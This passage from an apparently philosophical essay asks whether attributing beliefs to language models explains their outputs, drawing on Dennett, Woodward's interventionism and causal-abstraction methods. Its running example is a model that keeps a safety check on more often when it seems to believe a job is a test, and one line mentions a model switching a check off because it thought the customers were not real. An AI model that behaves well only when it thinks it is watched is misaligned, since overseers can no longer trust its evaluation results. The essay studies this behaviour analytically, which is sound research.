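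Patterns in this sense come in degrees. Geometry Matters reproduces a figure by Tyler Millhouse that shows six increasingly noisy checkerboard images of 65 kilobytes each. A compression program reduced the clean image to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, but did not shrink the noisiest.

In the records job, the model left the check on in 93 of 100 runs. A full record takes 100 bits, one for each run. A shorter description states the rule that the model left the check on, then lists the exceptions. Identifying a run takes 7 bits, because 7 bits can distinguish 128 possibilities, so listing the seven exceptions takes 49 bits. Recording the number of exceptions takes another 7, for a total of 56 bits plus a short sentence giving the rule. With fourteen exceptions, the total would be 105 bits and this method would save nothing, though more efficient codes can handle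 more exceptions.

By this test the pattern is real, but it supports only the statement that the model tends to leave the check on. That statement gives the frequency of the behaviour without explaining it, much as attributing a "dormitive virtue" to opium doesn't explain why it causes sleep. Adding a belief about whether each run is a test doesn't help if the belief predicts only whether the model left the check on. Recording the belief then takes one bit per run and conveys one bit about behaviour, so the attribution only restates the behaviour, as the vacuity charge holds.

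Now take a different job, in which the model has five rules to keep or break and keeps each of them about half the time. A hundred runs give 500 choices, so the record takes 500 bits. Listing five separate tendencies, each to keep one rule half the time, would save nothing. But suppose that in any one run the model nearly always keeps all five rules or breaks all five, with 20 exceptions among the 500 choices. We can then describe the record like this:

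| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| For each run, whether the model took it for a test | 100 |
| Which choices are exceptions (20, at 9 bits each) | 180 |
| How many exceptions there are | 9 |
| Total | 289 |

The attribution now helps predict behaviour, although the observer still infers the belief from behaviour alone. If the exceptions fall at random, an observer who has seen one of the five choices can predict any of the others correctly about 92% of the time. This success rate doesn't show that "took it for a test" is the right label, since intermittent caution would produce the same figures. The label would be justified only if the runs in which the model kept the rules were those with odd company names and suspiciously neat faults, or those in which it remarked on such things.

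Counting bits also helps us deal with an observer who always has an excuse. Dennett imagines someone defending a claim about a woman called Ella by saying that she didn't believe the gun was loaded, that she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, that she thought this because of some fantasy, and so on. Each excuse makes the description longer, and once the excuses take as many bits as the behaviour they excuse, there is no pattern left.

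More than one interpretation can pass Dennett's test. Two people might interpret Ella differently and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, each treating the occasional failure as noise, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks that both patterns could be real and that there need be no deeper fact about which beliefs she had. The same could happen with the model if "it thinks it is in a test" and "it follows instructions" turned out to predict equally well in the long run. Dennett's claim is much stronger than saying that we can't yet tell the two interpretations apart, and anyone who thinks that beliefs are inner states will want to look inside the model before accepting it.

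### Patterns in what language models do

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's remark that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The program with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party easily meets this description, since Park and colleagues wrote that goal into its starting description when they built it.

Language models without a written goal are harder cases. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, start from the idea that such a model is like a printing press, which passes on what people wrote and means nothing by it. They find this hard to reconcile with examples in which a model makes up a new name for a new thing, because no earlier writer used that name for that thing. If the model had beliefs and intentions, it could refer to the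 thing in the way people do. Interpretationists can hold that it has them if this hypothesis explains its behaviour well.

Anyone who treats beliefs as patterns in behaviour has to decide whether the pattern covers the model's behaviour in one conversation, in one copy of the program, or everywhere. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave the question open and refer readers to several philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide" applies the view to ChatGPT. The choice affects which beliefs can be attributed in the records job. If the believer is the model in a single run, the believer in run 41 may hold a belief that the one in run 42 lacks. If the believer is the model in general, its belief about this job can be at most a tendency to take such jobs for tests.

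The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has given the most detailed conditions. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that whether something has a belief depends only on facts near the surface, and not on how its brain or program is built. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever in the brain is responsible. For Schwitzgebel the surface includes conscious experience, so he introduces "belief\*" for systems that may have none, much as Chalmers does with "quasi-belief". A language model believes\* something, such as that Paris is the capital of France, roughly when:

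- it consistently says so when asked;
- it often says so, or relies on it, when the matter bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- all this stays stable unless new evidence turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel tested two models that much stronger ones have since replaced. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, said that iron is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. Schwitzgebel denied that it had a belief\* on the subject, though he thought that such models might well believe\* that Paris is the capital of France. So on his view, producing a sentence is not enough for having a belief. By his conditions, the model in the records job doesn't believe\* that it is in a test if all it did was leave one check on.

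He also describes a nursing robot that knows which drawer the pills are in. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. When they are due, the robot goes to the old drawer, asks whether anybody has moved them, and doesn't hold out an empty hand to the patient. We explain this behaviour by saying that the robot thought the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel notes that "because" need not introduce a cause in such explanations, as when we say that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential.

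### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its builders have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the reply stored for it. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, although it would talk like an intelligent person. If belief is a pattern in behaviour, the machine seems to have whatever beliefs a person who talked that way would have.

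Replying that no one could build it is weak, because a definition of belief should also cover imaginary cases. It couldn't be built because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Schwitzgebel accepts the consequence more or less openly, pointing out that on views like Dennett's, a thing made of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always acted like someone who does. Lederman and Mahowald likewise stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require them to be intelligent or conscious.

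It is easier to accept that the machine has beliefs than that those beliefs explain what it prints. Its builders wrote each entry separately, so someone could change its reply about the records job without changing any other. Its replies are consistent only because the builders had a certain kind of speaker in mind, and their thinking explains the reply. A language model's weights, by contrast, could store separate answers for at most a tiny fraction of the texts it can respond to, so the same machinery must produce a great many of its outputs. This is some reason to think that its patterns are not coincidences, though it doesn't show that the shared machinery contains anything like a belief.

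### Why the pattern exists

Saying that run 41 fits the pattern doesn't explain why the model keeps the rules in 93 runs out of 100. Someone who thinks beliefs are patterns in behaviour can reply that the model keeps the rules in this job because it does so in everything that looks like a test. This wider pattern includes other jobs, which are not part of what we set out to explain. But the widest pattern will still need another kind of explanation, since there is no wider one to cite.

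Dennett admits this and thinks it does little harm. In a later essay on Ryle, *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, he compares a mind to a bank balance. Having £100 in the bank means that the bank is disposed to honour payments up to that amount, hand out notes on request, and do much else of the kind. How the bank keeps track of this is a "wires and pulleys" question, and someone can be a financial genius without knowing the answer.

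Different processes can produce the same pattern. Dennett made some of his striped pictures by printing sharp bars and scattering errors over them. He made others by scattering dots more thickly in some places than others, then repeatedly recolouring each small group to match its majority until edges appeared. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are like the sharp bars, written in the brain and blurred by noise. Dennett thought that the pattern may come from many untidy processes instead. In his view, evolution shaped these processes to approximate what a rational agent would do, as it shaped birds' wings without writing the principles of aerodynamics into them.

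Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it trains on, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, we know roughly why the model's behaviour forms a human-like pattern, without having to find a state in the model that means "this is a test". *Fictionalism about Personas* sets out three accounts of why attributing beliefs and desires to language models predicts their behaviour well. The model may really have the character's mental states, simulate the character, or produce it as a novelist does. The author prefers the last account, partly because it is unclear how training would give a model such states. All three accounts are compatible with the same successful predictions.

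Attributing a belief to a model doesn't explain where the belief came from, but it still explains the single output, just as a doctor can explain a rash by measles without being able to say where measles came from.

Dennett also claims that his patterns have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its message makes more difference than changing the colour of its letters. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has found a causal power. This doesn't follow, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The sign example is convincing because someone could change the sign and count the customers, which would test for an effect rather than just observe a pattern.

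### Credences worked out from choices

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines how researchers measure credences in models. One method is to ask a model the same question a hundred times. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of its answers, the researchers attribute 95% confidence in that answer to it.

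This is a pattern in behaviour, but part of it is the user's doing. In its last step a model turns a score x for each possible token into a probability, using a setting called temperature, T:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely token more often, while raising it evens out the odds. Suppose that leaving the check on depended on a single choice between two tokens, and that the model left it on 93% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would do so over 99% of the time at 0.5 and about 78% of the time at 2. Presumably, changing the temperature wouldn't make the model any more or less sure that it was in a test. Keeling and Street consider treating the temperature used in training, typically 1, as the one that counts, but note that other sampling settings cause the same problem. Anyone who infers beliefs from how often a model does something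 has to say which settings reveal the model's own pattern of behaviour.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who talk of a model's credences mean real mental states. Economists often use credences only to summarise an agent's choices. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then we can represent the agent as maximising expected value, and only one set of credences will fit. But researchers attribute credences to models partly to gain insight into how the models process information, and Keeling and Street object that "causally inert formal constructs" derived from choices could give no such insight.

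Suppose a model will pay up to 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the job is a test, and that it values every penny equally. Its credence that the job is a test is then 0.7. Using this credence to explain why it pays 65 pence for the ticket would be circular, because we inferred the credence from what it will pay. But the same credence also implies that the model will pay up to 30 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the job is real, and that it will prefer betting on a test to betting on a coin landing heads. Either prediction could be wrong, so a credence inferred from some choices and checked against others is not empty. It can explain a choice in the way Ryle's inference-ticket does, by showing that the choice was to be expected. It doesn't show how the model produces the choice, because two models could make all the same choices through quite different computations, and we would have to assign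 them the same credences.

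## Beliefs as things that make a difference

We can find out whether a "Free Lunch" sign draws customers by changing the sign and counting the customers. The philosopher James Woodward has built an account of causal explanation, called interventionism, on experiments of this kind, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, the model's belief that it was in a test caused it to leave the check on if changing that belief, in the right way, would have changed whether the check stayed on.

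### Changing one thing in the right way

Interventionists treat causes and effects as variables, which can take at least two values. Let T be 1 if the model believes it is in a test and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be 1 if the model leaves the check on and 0 if it switches it off. Leaving the check on can be an effect even though it is an omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a gardener whose failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have made a difference to whether it died.

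The hard part is saying what "in the right way" means. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. If someone pushes the needle down only when the air pressure drops, however, the needle will go on predicting storms. In a drug trial, patients may get better because they know that someone is treating them, even if the drug does nothing. To exclude such cases, Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock place four conditions on an intervention. For the belief and the check, they are:

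- The intervention alone settles the value of T, so the usual causes of T no longer affect it.
- The intervention doesn't affect C by any route that bypasses T.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects C by such a route.
- The intervention leaves the other causes of C as they were.

Suppose a researcher tries to change the belief by adding "This is only a test" to the model's instructions. The model may not believe the sentence, or it may treat it as a hint to take care, which could affect the check whatever the model believed. If the company adds the sentence only to jobs with unusually strict rules, those rules may cause any difference.

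The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(T = 1) for setting T to 1 by an intervention. The effect of the belief on the check is then the difference between two probabilities:

P(C = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(C = 1 | do(T = 0))

This can be very different from what an observer sees. Suppose half the company's jobs come with strict instructions and half with loose ones. The model leaves the check on in 95% of the strict jobs and 45% of the loose ones, whether or not it believes the job is a test. But strict instructions also make a job look like a test, so the model takes 90% of the strict jobs for tests and only 10% of the loose ones. An observer would find that it leaves the check on in 90% of the jobs it takes for tests and 50% of the others. If the belief were set by intervention, the rate would be 70% either way, so the belief predicts the behaviour without affecting it.

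We can learn something new from this test, even though the definition may look circular because it explains causation in terms of interventions, which are themselves causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can check whether something is an intervention on T without already knowing whether T causes C. Woodward doesn't claim to reduce causation to anything else.

An explanation of a single event then has two parts, a general claim about what makes a difference to the outcome and a particular fact about the case. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives the example of Andrew, who, like about a quarter of people, sneezes in direct sunlight. We explain one of his sneezes by saying that sunlight makes him sneeze and that he had just gone into the sun. For the model, we would say that changing whether it believes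 it is being tested changes whether it leaves the check on, and that in run 41 it believed it was being tested. The general claim lets us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, such as what the model would have done if it had taken the customers to be real. Someone who says only that opium has a dormitive virtue can't tell us what change to the opium would stop it from putting people to sleep.

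Some explanations let us answer more of these questions than others, and some cite relationships that hold in more circumstances, which Woodward calls more stable. If the belief kept the check on in this job but had no effect once the company changed its file format, citing the belief would explain little. The belief's effect also depends on the model's wish to look well behaved, so the relationship can be no more stable than that wish.

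A belief may have caused a model's behaviour even if changing the belief leaves the behaviour the same. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* (Kroedel 2019) describes an apprentice assassin who shoots a victim while an expert stands by in case the apprentice loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, but the apprentice's shot still killed him, because the expert did not fire and, if the apprentice had not fired either, the victim would have survived. The model's instructions could be a similar backup if the model pays attention to the rule about the check only when it takes a job to be real. Researchers would then have to remove both the rule and the belief to see a difference in behaviour.

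The belief may also have two effects that cancel out. It might make the model more careful, because the model wants to look well behaved, and less careful, because no real customers could be harmed. If these effects were equally strong, changing the belief would leave the rate at 93 in a hundred, though researchers would see each effect if they held the other fixed.

### Beliefs in experiments on people

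Some philosophers argue that psychologists already explain behaviour this way. Psychologists seldom have strict laws of the mind to cite, and they often don't know which brain mechanism is responsible. But they can say how someone's perception or behaviour would have differed if a certain mental state had been different.

For example, people tend to see a shaded disc as a bump if its top is brighter and as a dent if its bottom is, because they assume light comes from above. In 2004 the psychologists Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch the shapes they were looking at. The bumps and dents people felt matched the shading that light from a different angle would produce. Afterwards, people saw the shapes differently. Their judgements of how light or dark a surface was also shifted, although the training had not included that task. The training gave people other new beliefs,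 such as that they had taken part in an experiment, but these would undermine the explanation only if they affected what people saw by some route other than the assumption about light.

Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, applies the interventionist account to beliefs of the kind Dennett describes. Jim says he is going to get a cup of coffee, and Jane predicts that he will go to the kitchen. If she is good at predicting Jim, she can also tell that he would go to the cafeteria if he thought the coffee in the kitchen had run out. So the patterns Jane relies on already involve claims about what Jim would do if he believed something else. If these claims hold under interventions, his belief is a cause, even if no particular state of his brain corresponds to it. Dennett had described his own theory as a sort of logical behaviourism. Eronen disagrees with him here, since a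 belief that was only a pattern in Jim's behaviour could not cause that behaviour.

Eronen does not claim that successful prediction guarantees causation, and cites experiments on misleading information as further support. People watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, later receive a description that mentions a red hat, and tend to report that the hat was red. Eronen takes the description to be an intervention on their belief about the event. But they might say "red" only because the description mentioned it, without believing it. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised this problem in 1985 and tested for it by leaving the suggested answer out of the options. The misled participants then chose the original item about as often as participants who had not been misled. Telling a language model that it is being tested raises the same problem, because the words enter its context window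 and can affect its output whether or not it believes them.

### The vacuity charge as a question about variables

Interventionism lets us state the vacuity charge more exactly. Two variables can be cause and effect only if someone could, at least in principle, set each without thereby setting the other. Franklin-Hall counts variables as distinct only if every combination of their values is possible. A driver's mood and the state of the road are distinct, because an angry or a serene driver can be on a wet or a dry road. But a car can't travel at 50 miles an hour without exceeding 30, so its speed and whether it exceeds 30 are not distinct variables. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) builds a similar condition, called independent manipulability, into interventionism. The manipulation needn't be possible in practice. We can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides because we know what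 would happen if the gravity were different, though no one can change it.

For the belief and the check, there are four combinations:

| T: believes it is in a test | C: leaves the check on | If "believes" means "leaves the check on" | If the belief is a separate state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible: it plays safe for its examiners |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible | Possible: it takes the shortcut because no real customers can come to harm |
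| 0 | 1 | Impossible | Possible: it takes the job to be real and obeys its instructions |
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible: it takes the job to be real and wants to finish quickly |

If "believes" just means "leaves the check on", nobody could change the belief and then see what happened to the check, because changing one is changing the other. The belief therefore can't cause the behaviour, and citing it doesn't tell us what the model would have done without it. Any attribution of this kind merely restates the behaviour. The same is true if we replace "leaves the check on" with a broader phrase such as "acts carefully", as long as leaving the check on is the careful act we want to explain.

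If an observer can say only that the belief was whatever made the model leave the check on, they may still be referring to a cause. But they have given us no idea how to change it. Some statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, hold that a causal claim has no clear meaning when we have no idea what changing the cause would involve.

A tendency passes this test for a single output, but not for the rate of 93 in a hundred. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* that opium has the power to cause sleep, yet a smoker who has also taken a stimulant may stay awake. Similarly, the model could have had the tendency without producing the output in run 41, so the tendency can explain that output a little, as Davidson said of solubility.

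An observer who wants to explain the rate has to say what the belief depends on and what else it affects. Perhaps the model forms the belief when the company has an odd name, and the belief affects the model's closing report as well as the check. Giving the company an ordinary name should then change the belief, and with it both the check and the report. Changing the belief directly, without changing the name, should also change both. But if someone outside the model switches the check off, the model should still believe that the job is a test. Any of these predictions could be false, so experiments can now test whether the belief explains the behaviour.

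People seem to choose belief attributions as if they were causal claims of this sort. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, showed 41 people in the United States animations of a player searching closed boxes for keys to reach a treasure chest. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to say them. If the player walks to box 1, for instance, "The player believes that box 2 is empty" may well be true, but "The player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" sounds like a much better explanation.

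The researchers used a computer model of a rational player to score each statement in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativity was how much the statement would tell a listener. Causal relevance depended on how likely the player's actions would have been if an intervention had made the belief true or false. Rankings based on causal relevance correlated at 0.81 with people's average rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and adding them to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82.

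The experiment does not separate these factors cleanly, because the rankings based on causal relevance correlated at 0.81 with those based on accuracy and informativity together. It also provides evidence only about which attributions people prefer. Participants readily attributed beliefs to an animated figure whose path the researchers had designed, so an attribution isn't correct just because people intend it as a causal explanation.

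### Whether the computation leaves the belief anything to do

A language model's output probabilities follow entirely from its weights and the tokens in its context window. Anyone with the weights could calculate these probabilities without mentioning a belief, so the belief may seem to have nothing left to do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the corresponding argument about minds and brains, known as the exclusion argument. Weslake presents the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

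- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties, although physical properties necessitate them.
- Every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties.
- Some events have causal explanations in terms of mental properties.
- An event that has a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties has no causal explanation in terms of any others.

Kim concluded that mental properties could be causes only if they reduced to physical ones. His argument assumes that physical effects have sufficient physical causes. This assumption is especially hard to reject for a language model, because engineers built the whole mechanism and can rerun it.

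In 1982 Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson made a similar argument about dispositions. A fragile glass breaks because of the bonds between its molecules. Something else could be fragile because of different bonds, so fragility is not the same property as having these bonds. If the bonds fully account for the breaking, then fragility does not cause it. Kistler replies that a disposition and its causal basis are one property, which we can attribute either by what it does or in scientific terms. He adds that this property may belong to the whole object and need not be identical with any property of its molecules.

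Jackson and Philip Pettit later described how a property could explain an event without strictly causing it. Suppose boiling water cracks a sealed flask. A particular molecule broke the first bond in the glass, and the water's temperature added no further push. But at that temperature, some molecule or other was almost certain to hit hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say the temperature "programs" for the cracking, and call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. If the belief explains the model's behaviour in this way, we learn something we could not learn from a list of every number the model computed in run 41, which is that the model would probably have left the check on even if the details of its computation had been a little different.

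Stephen Yablo goes further and argues that the higher-level property can be the cause. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring it about and no more, so the cause here is that the target was red. Similarly, many patterns of activity in the model might amount to the belief that it is in a test. If the model would have left the check on with any of them, the belief is more proportional to the behaviour than the exact pattern in run 41 is.

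Interventionists have a more direct reply to Kim. To show that the belief does nothing, we would have to change it while holding the underlying numbers fixed, and find that the behaviour stayed the same. But nobody can change the belief without changing the numbers. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Eronen agrees and points out that scientists do not require lower-level states to be held fixed in other cases. If they did, they would have to say that a newspaper's editorial policy can't affect how people vote unless it is identical with some lower-level state.

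Michael Baumgartner objects that if we let the underlying states change along with the belief, the belief will automatically count as a cause of whatever they cause. Eronen answers that this would follow only if each belief had a single underlying physical variable. Each belief has many, and some of these variables can affect behaviour in circumstances where changing the belief would not change them. We therefore have to investigate whether the belief has a more stable and general relationship to the behaviour than the underlying variables do.

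This seems right about language models, where changing one number might affect the output for one text but not for another. But the general dispute continues. Weslake thinks interventionists can reject the fourth claim, but that their reply to one version of the argument exposes a limitation in their theory. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) set out what they consider the strongest version of the argument and propose a new way to overcome it.

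### Beliefs that work like total cholesterol

Even if beliefs can be causes in general, "believes it is in a test" may not name a single cause. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) describe a similar problem with total cholesterol. It includes LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which they take to protect against it. Suppose a patient's total rises from 200 to 220. The risk of heart disease goes up if the extra 20 is LDL and down if it is HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on that risk.

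In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward excludes ambiguous causes of this kind by requiring a higher-level cause to have the same effect, or the same probabilities of different effects, in all or almost all the ways it can be realised. The temperature of a gas meets this condition. Countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and in a container of a given size almost all of them produce the same pressure.

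A model's belief that it is in a test may not have one consistent effect on its behaviour. An observer might say that a model "thinks it is in a test" because it expects to be graded or because it thinks the customers don't exist. Expecting a grade gives it a reason to leave the check on, while thinking the customers don't exist gives it one less reason to do so. Anthropic's first explanation of what Mythos 5 did in the public registry relied on the second kind of belief. If researchers tried to give a model "the belief that it is in a test", they might make it expect a grade in some runs and think the customers are imaginary in others, and the results would be mixed.

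Doctors deal with the problem by measuring LDL and HDL separately, and we can likewise replace the belief about tests with two narrower ones. The explanation is then less simple but more informative, provided that each narrower belief has consistent effects. But if we had to divide the belief again for every new output, we would end up with a separate belief for each output, just as Malebranche's opponents ended up giving fire a separate power for each of its effects.

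### Who chooses the variables

Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists allow too many variables, and that proportionality does not solve the problem. We could use a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, where we would naturally contrast red targets with targets of any other colour. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet target and not at a cyan one, so each value of the cause corresponds to one value of the effect. Woodward's definition of proportionality strictly requires nothing more, so it gives us no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

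If we also require the variable to cover all the ways the pecking could come about, the best explanation would be that someone had either shown the pigeon a red target, given it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain electrically, since any of these would make it peck. No scientist would offer that as an explanation. Franklin-Hall finds that requiring stability as well does not help, and concludes that interventionists need stricter limits on which variables count. In her view, every theory of causal explanation faces some form of this problem.

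The corresponding explanation for the model would be that it thought it was in a test, was obeying its instructions, had run out of time, or was in some other state that leads it to leave checks on. This explanation is empty in the same way as an appeal to a dormitive virtue. Interventionism alone therefore does not rule out empty explanations, because we can choose a variable so inclusive that its link to the behaviour is nearly true by definition.

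One reasonable limit is to require that a variable have consistent effects beyond the behaviour we started with. A model that suspects a test may say so in its report and follow other rules more strictly, whereas a model that has run out of time will do neither. The long list of alternatives therefore has no consistent effect on anything except the check. This requirement does not always settle which variable is best, but it excludes variables constructed just to fit one output.

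### Matching a belief to a computation

With language models, we can also require the variable to correspond to something in the computation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed a formal test for this, called causal abstraction. Researchers begin with a simple causal model of how a network might get from input to output, then propose which part of the network's internal activity plays the role of each variable. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if changing that activity always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

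One of their examples is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that it adds the first two to get a subtotal, S, and then adds the third. We also think that a particular group of numbers in one layer carries S. We can test this with what they call an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6, and if we are right, S was 3.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity of the group. Here S should be 9.
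3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the group's activity with the recorded activity and let the network compute the rest as usual.
4. Work out what the simple model predicts. S is now 9 and the third number is still 3, so the output should be 12.
5. Compare this with what the network outputs.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the output is still 6, the group seems to make no difference, and if it is 15, the group may carry the total of all three numbers instead of the subtotal. Researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the prediction.

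To test for the belief in the same way, they could record activity from a job that looks like a test and insert it while the model works on one that looks real. If they have found the right activity, the model should leave the check on more often and be more likely to mention a test in its report, even though nothing in its context window suggests one. This is closer to an ideal intervention than adding a sentence to the instructions, because the text stays the same. But the inserted activity might carry something else that affects the check, such as how strict the instructions were. The two jobs should therefore be as similar as possible, except that only one looks like a test. Experiments that steer a model or implant a belief in it need similar precautions.

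A match also means less if researchers can choose any function of the activity. With a complicated enough function, they could make almost any simple model fit, much as a defender of a belief attribution can make it fit any behaviour by adding enough excuses. They can guard against this by allowing only simple functions, such as the activity along a few directions, and by testing the match on inputs they did not use to find it.

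A representationalist would take a good match as strong evidence that the model has the belief. For Eronen, a belief could be a cause even if researchers found no such match. Climate scientists treat the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuation in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores, as a cause of changes in the weather, although its relationship to the movements of individual particles is too complex to trace. If the model's belief were like that, researchers would have to change it by changing the model's evidence, rather than by replacing a particular piece of activity, and then rule out other ways that evidence could affect the check.

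## Explanations that leave beliefs out

A belief attribution is not empty if we can say what would count against it, but it may still be false. Skinner compared inner causes to phlogiston, a false explanation that was not empty. If burning things give off a substance, they should get lighter, and chemists abandoned phlogiston partly because metals get heavier when they burn. Oxygen explained burning better and made phlogiston unnecessary. Several explanations of what language models do would make beliefs unnecessary in the same way.

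*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a rival explanation that leaves beliefs out. It must be incompatible with the belief explanation, and it must be the better of the two. "The model left the check on because of its weights" fails the first condition, because any belief the model has also depends on its weights.

### Predicting the next token

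The best-known rival to belief-based explanations is in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). If we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan thinks we have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of published text. The same kind of question gets "little star" from "Twinkle twinkle", although "twinkle twinkle little" states no fact that anyone could know. So knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Containing that fact isn't enough for belief either, since an encyclopedia contains it and has no beliefs.

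On this account, the model left the check on because leaving it on is a likely continuation of a text whose instructions forbid switching it off. Later training on people's ratings makes little difference to the argument, since we then ask which likely words the raters would approve of.

Shanahan considered the reply that a model might develop something like beliefs because they help it predict text. He answered that the model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, since the model has no access to anything outside the text. Researchers have since trained probes that separate true statements from false ones quite well. This counts against Shanahan's answer but doesn't refute it, because the probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear, as Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What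 They Say?*

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that the earlier paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He rejects many readers' interpretation that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. The word fits best with creatures that find things out and then act differently. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water. "Belief" needs fewer caveats as engineers add images, tools and a body to the bare model. By this standard, the word fits the model in the records job better than it fits a simple chatbot, since that model detects that the job has halted, examines the faulty records and changes what it does.

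Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that next-token prediction and belief are competing explanations. Completing "2 + 2 =", for example, is both a prediction task and a sum. Even if the two explanations competed, "it predicts the next token" would be a poor one, because it would fit just as well if the model had switched the check off. It is simpler than the belief explanation, but simplicity is a reason to prefer an explanation only when the alternatives are otherwise equally good.

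They do accept that training can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without appeal to a mental state. Models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, which may fully explain why a model describes feelings of its own. Training might also fully explain why a model writes "this may be a test" if the remark had no connection with anything else the model did.

The way developers trained a model explains why it has the mechanisms it has, but not necessarily what those mechanisms do. Suppose a school rewards two pupils for high marks in arithmetic. One learns to add, and the other memorises the answers to questions that the teacher reuses. The reward helps explain both pupils' marks, but we can't use it to predict which pupil will pass a test set by another teacher. Similarly, training on text and ratings could produce a model that works out whether it is being tested, or one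 that reacts to the words "do not switch off".

### Reacting to surface cues

The second of those models would leave the check on without registering anything about tests. This kind of explanation does compete with one that attributes a belief, and it has sometimes been right. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, convinced some people that it understood them. Lederman and Mahowald point out that describing it as a table of stored responses is more accurate than saying it understood, because the table also predicts its mistakes.

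Language models have made mistakes of this kind too. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to a surgeon, who says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave that answer to a version of the riddle in which the mother had died in the crash. They seem to have given the answer to the familiar version without taking the changed detail into account.

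Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such failures. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" largely because they received the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry". In both cases, something interfered with an ability that may have been present.

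Relying on cues is also compatible with having beliefs. Someone who hears drops on the window comes to believe that it is raining. The important difference is between cues that each produce their own response directly and cues that produce one shared state, which then affects many responses. Suppose five features can make a task look like a test, and the model has four ways of being careful. If each feature triggered each response directly, the model would need twenty learned links. If the features all produced a single state that triggered the responses, it would need nine, five into the state and four out of it.

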